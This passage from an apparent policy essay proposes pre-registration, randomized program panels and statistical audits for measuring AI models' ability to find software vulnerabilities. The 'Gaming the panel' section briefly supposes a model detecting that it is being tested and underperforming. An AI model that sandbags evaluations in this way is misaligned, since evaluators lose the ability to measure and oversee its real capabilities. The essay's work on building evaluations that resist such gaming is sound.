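- the rule for stopping
- what counts as a success, and who will judge it

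The list of targets prevents the developer from scanning 1,000 programs and later presenting the best 50 as the whole test. The stopping rule matters for a less obvious reason. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of runs, and a developer runs it on each target until it succeeds once. If the first success comes on run n, the developer reports a rate of 1/n for that target. Over many targets, these rates average

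Σ (0.9^(n−1) × 0.1) / n = 0.1 × ln(10) / 0.9 ≈ 26%

The developer has published every run and still reports more than twice the true rate. Dividing all the successes by all the runs would give the right answer, and so would fixing the number of runs in advance.

Registering a definition of success in advance prevents the outcome switching that Kaplan and Irvin suspected in the older heart trials. Anthropic reported that its work on the Linux kernel produced exploits for local users but no remote attack. A developer with no registered aim could have reported only the local exploits and called the campaign a success.

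The register would be of little use without results, so each developer would have to report totals by a deadline, including for campaigns that found nothing. The totals would cover runs, cost, candidates, reviewed findings, valid findings and duplicates. Readers could then put limits on the effect of missing reports. If developers report on a share r of the registered targets, and the model succeeded on a share s of those, its success rate on all of them must lie between

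rs and rs + (1 − r)

If 64% of results are reported, as in the clinical trials that DeVito and colleagues checked, and half of those are successes, the success rate across all results is between 32% and 68%. If 95% are reported, it is between about 48% and 53%. Without a register, nobody knows what share of results has been reported, so nobody can calculate this range.

A developer could also run campaigns that it never registers. An auditor with access to its computing records could check whether 300 randomly chosen scanning jobs appear in the register. If all 300 did, unregistered jobs would probably make up no more than 1% of the total. The evaluators now working inside AI companies could do this check if their agreements allowed them to publish the result.

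### The same software for every new model

Registration makes a developer's results easier to interpret, but developers would still choose different targets. To compare models, an independent body such as the UK AI Security Institute could pick perhaps 200 programs at random from a published list of widely used software. It would then scan those same programs with each new model, spending the same amount each time. Reviewers would check the findings without knowing which model made them.

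A random draw lets the results stand for the whole list, not only for programs that a company found convenient. Using the same programs for every model also makes comparisons much more precise, because a program with many flaws raises every model's count. If σ is the standard deviation of the number of flaws found per program, ρ is the correlation between two models' counts, and m is the number of programs, the variance of the difference between their averages is

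2σ²(1 − ρ) / m

Suppose σ is 4 and ρ is 0.8. With a shared panel of 200 programs, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.35 flaws per program. Two separate panels of 200 would give a margin of 0.78, and each would need about 1,000 programs to match the shared panel.

The cost seems manageable. If scanning costs $1,000 per program and each program yields five candidate findings that cost $400 each to check, testing one model would cost $600,000, less than 1% of the credits Anthropic offered for Project Glasswing. Testing at a second budget level would cost more but would show whether a model's lead depends on how much its user spends.

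However, the panel would become less useful over time, because maintainers fix the flaws that the first model finds and later models may learn about them in training. The testers could replace a quarter of the programs each round and scan the new ones with both the previous model and the latest. They could then compare each pair of successive models on fresh code and link the comparisons into a longer series. This would require developers to keep old models available, which they often have no commercial reason to do.

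### Measuring what a model misses

Planted flaws, like those in DARPA's competition, let testers count the artificial flaws that a model misses. Sealed flaws are real vulnerabilities that a maintainer knows about but hasn't published, so no model can have seen them in training. Testers could use them to count the real flaws that a model misses.

Curl had a suitable set of vulnerabilities in September 2026, when Stenberg announced 22 that the project would publish the following month. A tester trusted by the maintainers could have run several models on the vulnerable version of curl before publication. If a model had found eight of the 22, its detection rate would have been 36%, with an interval from 17% to 59%. Pooling results from several projects would narrow the interval.

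Testing on sealed flaws probably overstates a model's ability, because other people or tools have already found them. A model's detection rate on flaws that nobody has found could be much lower. Planted flaws can be made harder to find, but only as hard as the people planting them can imagine, so it would be better to use both kinds.

### A field for the tool

A CVE record should distinguish between three cases that now look the same: no AI was involved, nobody asked, or the reporter preferred not to say. If AI was involved, the record should also state whether it searched alone, helped a person search, or only wrote the report.

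Reporters could still conceal their use of AI, but a confidential survey would show how often they do. Suppose researchers asked the finders behind 1,000 randomly chosen records and learned that AI had contributed to 104 of the discoveries, but that only 26 of those records credited it. The records would then credit AI in 25% of the discoveries it contributed to. Every current estimate of AI's share lacks this number. Analysts could also use it to correct estimates for later months, as long as reporters' habits stayed the same. The survey couldn't reach finders who aren't named in any record or advisory.

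### Auditing the unreviewed findings

One part of the system could start immediately. A random sample of 400 from Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates would show how many of them are valid. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 400)

where p is the share of valid findings among the unreviewed candidates:

| Valid share among the 31,590 | Margin of error | Margin in findings |
|---|---|---|
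| 50% | 4.9 points | about 1,500 |
| 70% | 4.5 points | about 1,400 |
| 90% | 2.9 points | about 900 |

Suppose the outside firms judged 280 of the 400 valid. The estimated number of valid findings would be the 6,009 they had already accepted plus 0.7 × 31,590, or about 28,100 of the 37,966 candidates. That is 74%, give or take four points, compared with a worst-case range of 16% to 99%. The work would be modest, since the firms completed about 400 reviews between early October and early November.

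The draw has to be one that Anthropic can't influence:

1. Anthropic publishes a hash for every candidate, not only for those now in its ledger.
2. Once the list is public, an outside auditor picks 400 entries using a number nobody could have predicted, such as the next national lottery draw.
3. The firms review these along with their ordinary work, without knowing which ones belong to the audit.
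4. The auditor publishes the verdicts, and the number of findings the firms couldn't assess.

The same 400 reviews could also provide an estimate of how many candidates are duplicates or have inflated severity ratings. But they would be based on the firms' standard for a valid finding, which is broader than curl's. Asking maintainers to judge a small part of the sample would show how much this difference affects the results.

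An auditor may want to look harder at the severe findings, which are rarer and matter more. This is fine as long as every finding has a known chance of selection. The method, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each sampled finding as 1/π findings, where π was its chance of selection:

estimated total = Σ y_i / π_i

Here y_i is 1 if finding i is valid and 0 if it isn't. A finding with a one-in-30 chance of being drawn counts as 30 findings when it is drawn, so every finding counts once on average across possible draws.

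Suppose the model had rated 6,000 of the unreviewed findings severe and 25,590 less severe, and the auditor drew 200 from each group:

| Group | Findings | Sampled | Valid | Each counts as | Estimated valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 6,000 | 200 | 160 | 30 | 4,800 |
| Less severe | 25,590 | 200 | 100 | 128 | 12,795 |

The raw share is 260 of 400, or 65%. The weighted estimate is lower, at 17,595 of 31,590, or 56%, because the less severe findings are much more numerous. The overall margin of error rises slightly, to about 5.7 points, but the margin for severe findings is 5.5 points. A simple draw of 400 would have included only about 76 severe findings, and the margin for them would have been about nine points.

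The same weights would remove the bias from any selective record if readers knew each result's chance of publication. They can't correct for bias in the reviews Anthropic has already done, because nobody outside the company knows what chance each candidate had. They also can't account for candidates that had no chance, because calculating their weights would require dividing by zero.

### Would this help attackers?

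Attackers would learn from a public list of upcoming targets which software a powerful model is about to search for flaws. The register should therefore keep the targets secret and publish only a hash of them until the flaws are fixed. Totals for runs, costs and failures reveal much less, but they still carry some risk. For example, criminals who read that a model finds a severe flaw in image codecs for every $500 spent would learn where to spend their own money. Reporting totals over broad groups of software reduces this risk if each group is large enough. Web browsers would be too small a group, because a separate figure for them would nearly identify the products.

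Developers may also argue that publishing any accurate measure of a model's ability encourages people to steal or misuse it. That argument is hard to reconcile with announcing thousands of zero-days at a launch. It also weakens as weaker competitors catch up. Lbath and colleagues note that GLM 5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building browser exploits and came out only four months after partners got access to Mythos Preview. Once a comparable model is out, keeping the older model's success rate secret does little to prevent theft or misuse.

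### The burden on maintainers

Scanning a random panel of programs would produce more reports for maintainers, who already have too many. If a model found two valid flaws in each of 200 programs, maintainers would receive 400 reports, and then more from the next model. The audit of Anthropic's findings would add fewer, perhaps 280, to the 5,087 Anthropic has already sent.

Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and that funders pay for reviews and patches before further discovery. They report that maintainers accepted 69% of one programme's patches, so a proposed fix often saves work, but not always. The panel's budget should include the cost of fixing what it finds. If money is short, a smaller panel is better than a large one whose findings nobody can handle, since precision falls only with the square root of the number of programs.

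### Trade secrets

Drug companies and researchers had similar worries. Laine and colleagues recall fears that registration would be burdensome and would stifle competition, before the number of registered trials soared. Anyone who wanted to publish in those journals had to register, so the increase doesn't prove that the fears were wrong. It does show that companies will accept some disclosure when refusing would hurt them more than disclosing.

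An AI developer could keep its prompts and agent software secret and still report tokens, list prices and results. But readers might then be unable to tell whether the model or the agent raised a score, because a better agent can help as much as a better model. The fixed panel would help with this if the testers also ran every model with the same public agent.

A register of search campaigns should show every exemption and its expiry date, even if it doesn't show what the exemption covers. In the US trial register, DeVito and colleagues had to leave out 666 overdue trials that had official permission to delay, about 14% of those due, but they could at least count them. They couldn't tell whether the law covered some other trials, because the registry keeps one of the deciding facts confidential.

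### Gaming the panel

A secret panel wouldn't stay secret for long, because when testers run a model on the developer's servers, the developer can see the code they send. The developer could then train its next model on that code or tune its agent to it. Renewing a quarter of the panel helps detect this, since a model trained on the old programs should do noticeably worse on the new ones. GPT-6 Astra showed this kind of gap when it scored much lower on the rebuilt ExploitBench.

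Some developers might prefer a low score because a high one could lead to restrictions. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform without anyone intending it. Testers could compare a model's panel results with its results in registered campaigns on similar software. If it found many flaws for paying customers but few on the panel, the gap would need an explanation.

### Developers who stay outside

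If developers could try the panel privately before deciding whether to join, those with good results would join and the average would be too high. Selective publication in journals made antidepressants look better in the same way. Developers should therefore commit in advance to taking part, for example with every model they release over the next two years. This copies the most important feature of registered reports, which is deciding to publish before anyone knows the result.

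Testers don't need anyone's permission to run an open-weight model. They can also buy access to most commercial models, though safeguards may block some of the work. Only the developer or a government with legal powers can arrange tests of restricted models and those that a company uses only internally, which are likely to be the strongest.

### Criminals and states

No register would include the searches of a criminal gang or an intelligence agency. The panel could still help defenders plan by showing what an attacker with a given model and budget might find. It wouldn't reveal how many attackers have that model, what they do with it or how often they succeed. Estimates of actual attacks would continue to depend on incident reports, machines set up to attract attackers, and investigations after break-ins.

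A register that covered only companies would leave out government agencies, which run some of the best-funded searches for flaws. Agencies that test models or search for flaws might ask for an exemption on security grounds, and clinical trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record of reporting on time.

### When delay or totals are enough

Many of the objections concern details that could come out later, or that readers don't need at all:

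| Information | Delayed release | Release as totals |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that the maintainer will fix | Enough | Enough for counting |
| A flaw in equipment that never gets updates | Not enough, since the danger doesn't end | Enough for counting |
| Failed runs and costs | Unnecessary in most cases | Enough |
| Flaws that partners fixed quietly | Helpful | Enough for counting |
| Results of an internal-only model | Enough for history, too late for a warning | Safer, but still reveals the model's strength |
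| Flaws that a model missed | No help | No help |
| Searches by criminals and states | No help | No help |

Models used only inside the developer are the hardest case. If a developer publishes a strong model's results a year late, researchers will eventually have an accurate trend, but defenders will have lost time they needed to prepare. Publishing totals immediately would give defenders that time, but it would also let rivals see how far ahead the developer is. A compromise would be to give the figures to a government body at once and to the public after a fixed period. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight months on security benchmarks, so if the period were much longer than that, anyone could download a model with similar abilities before the public saw the figures.
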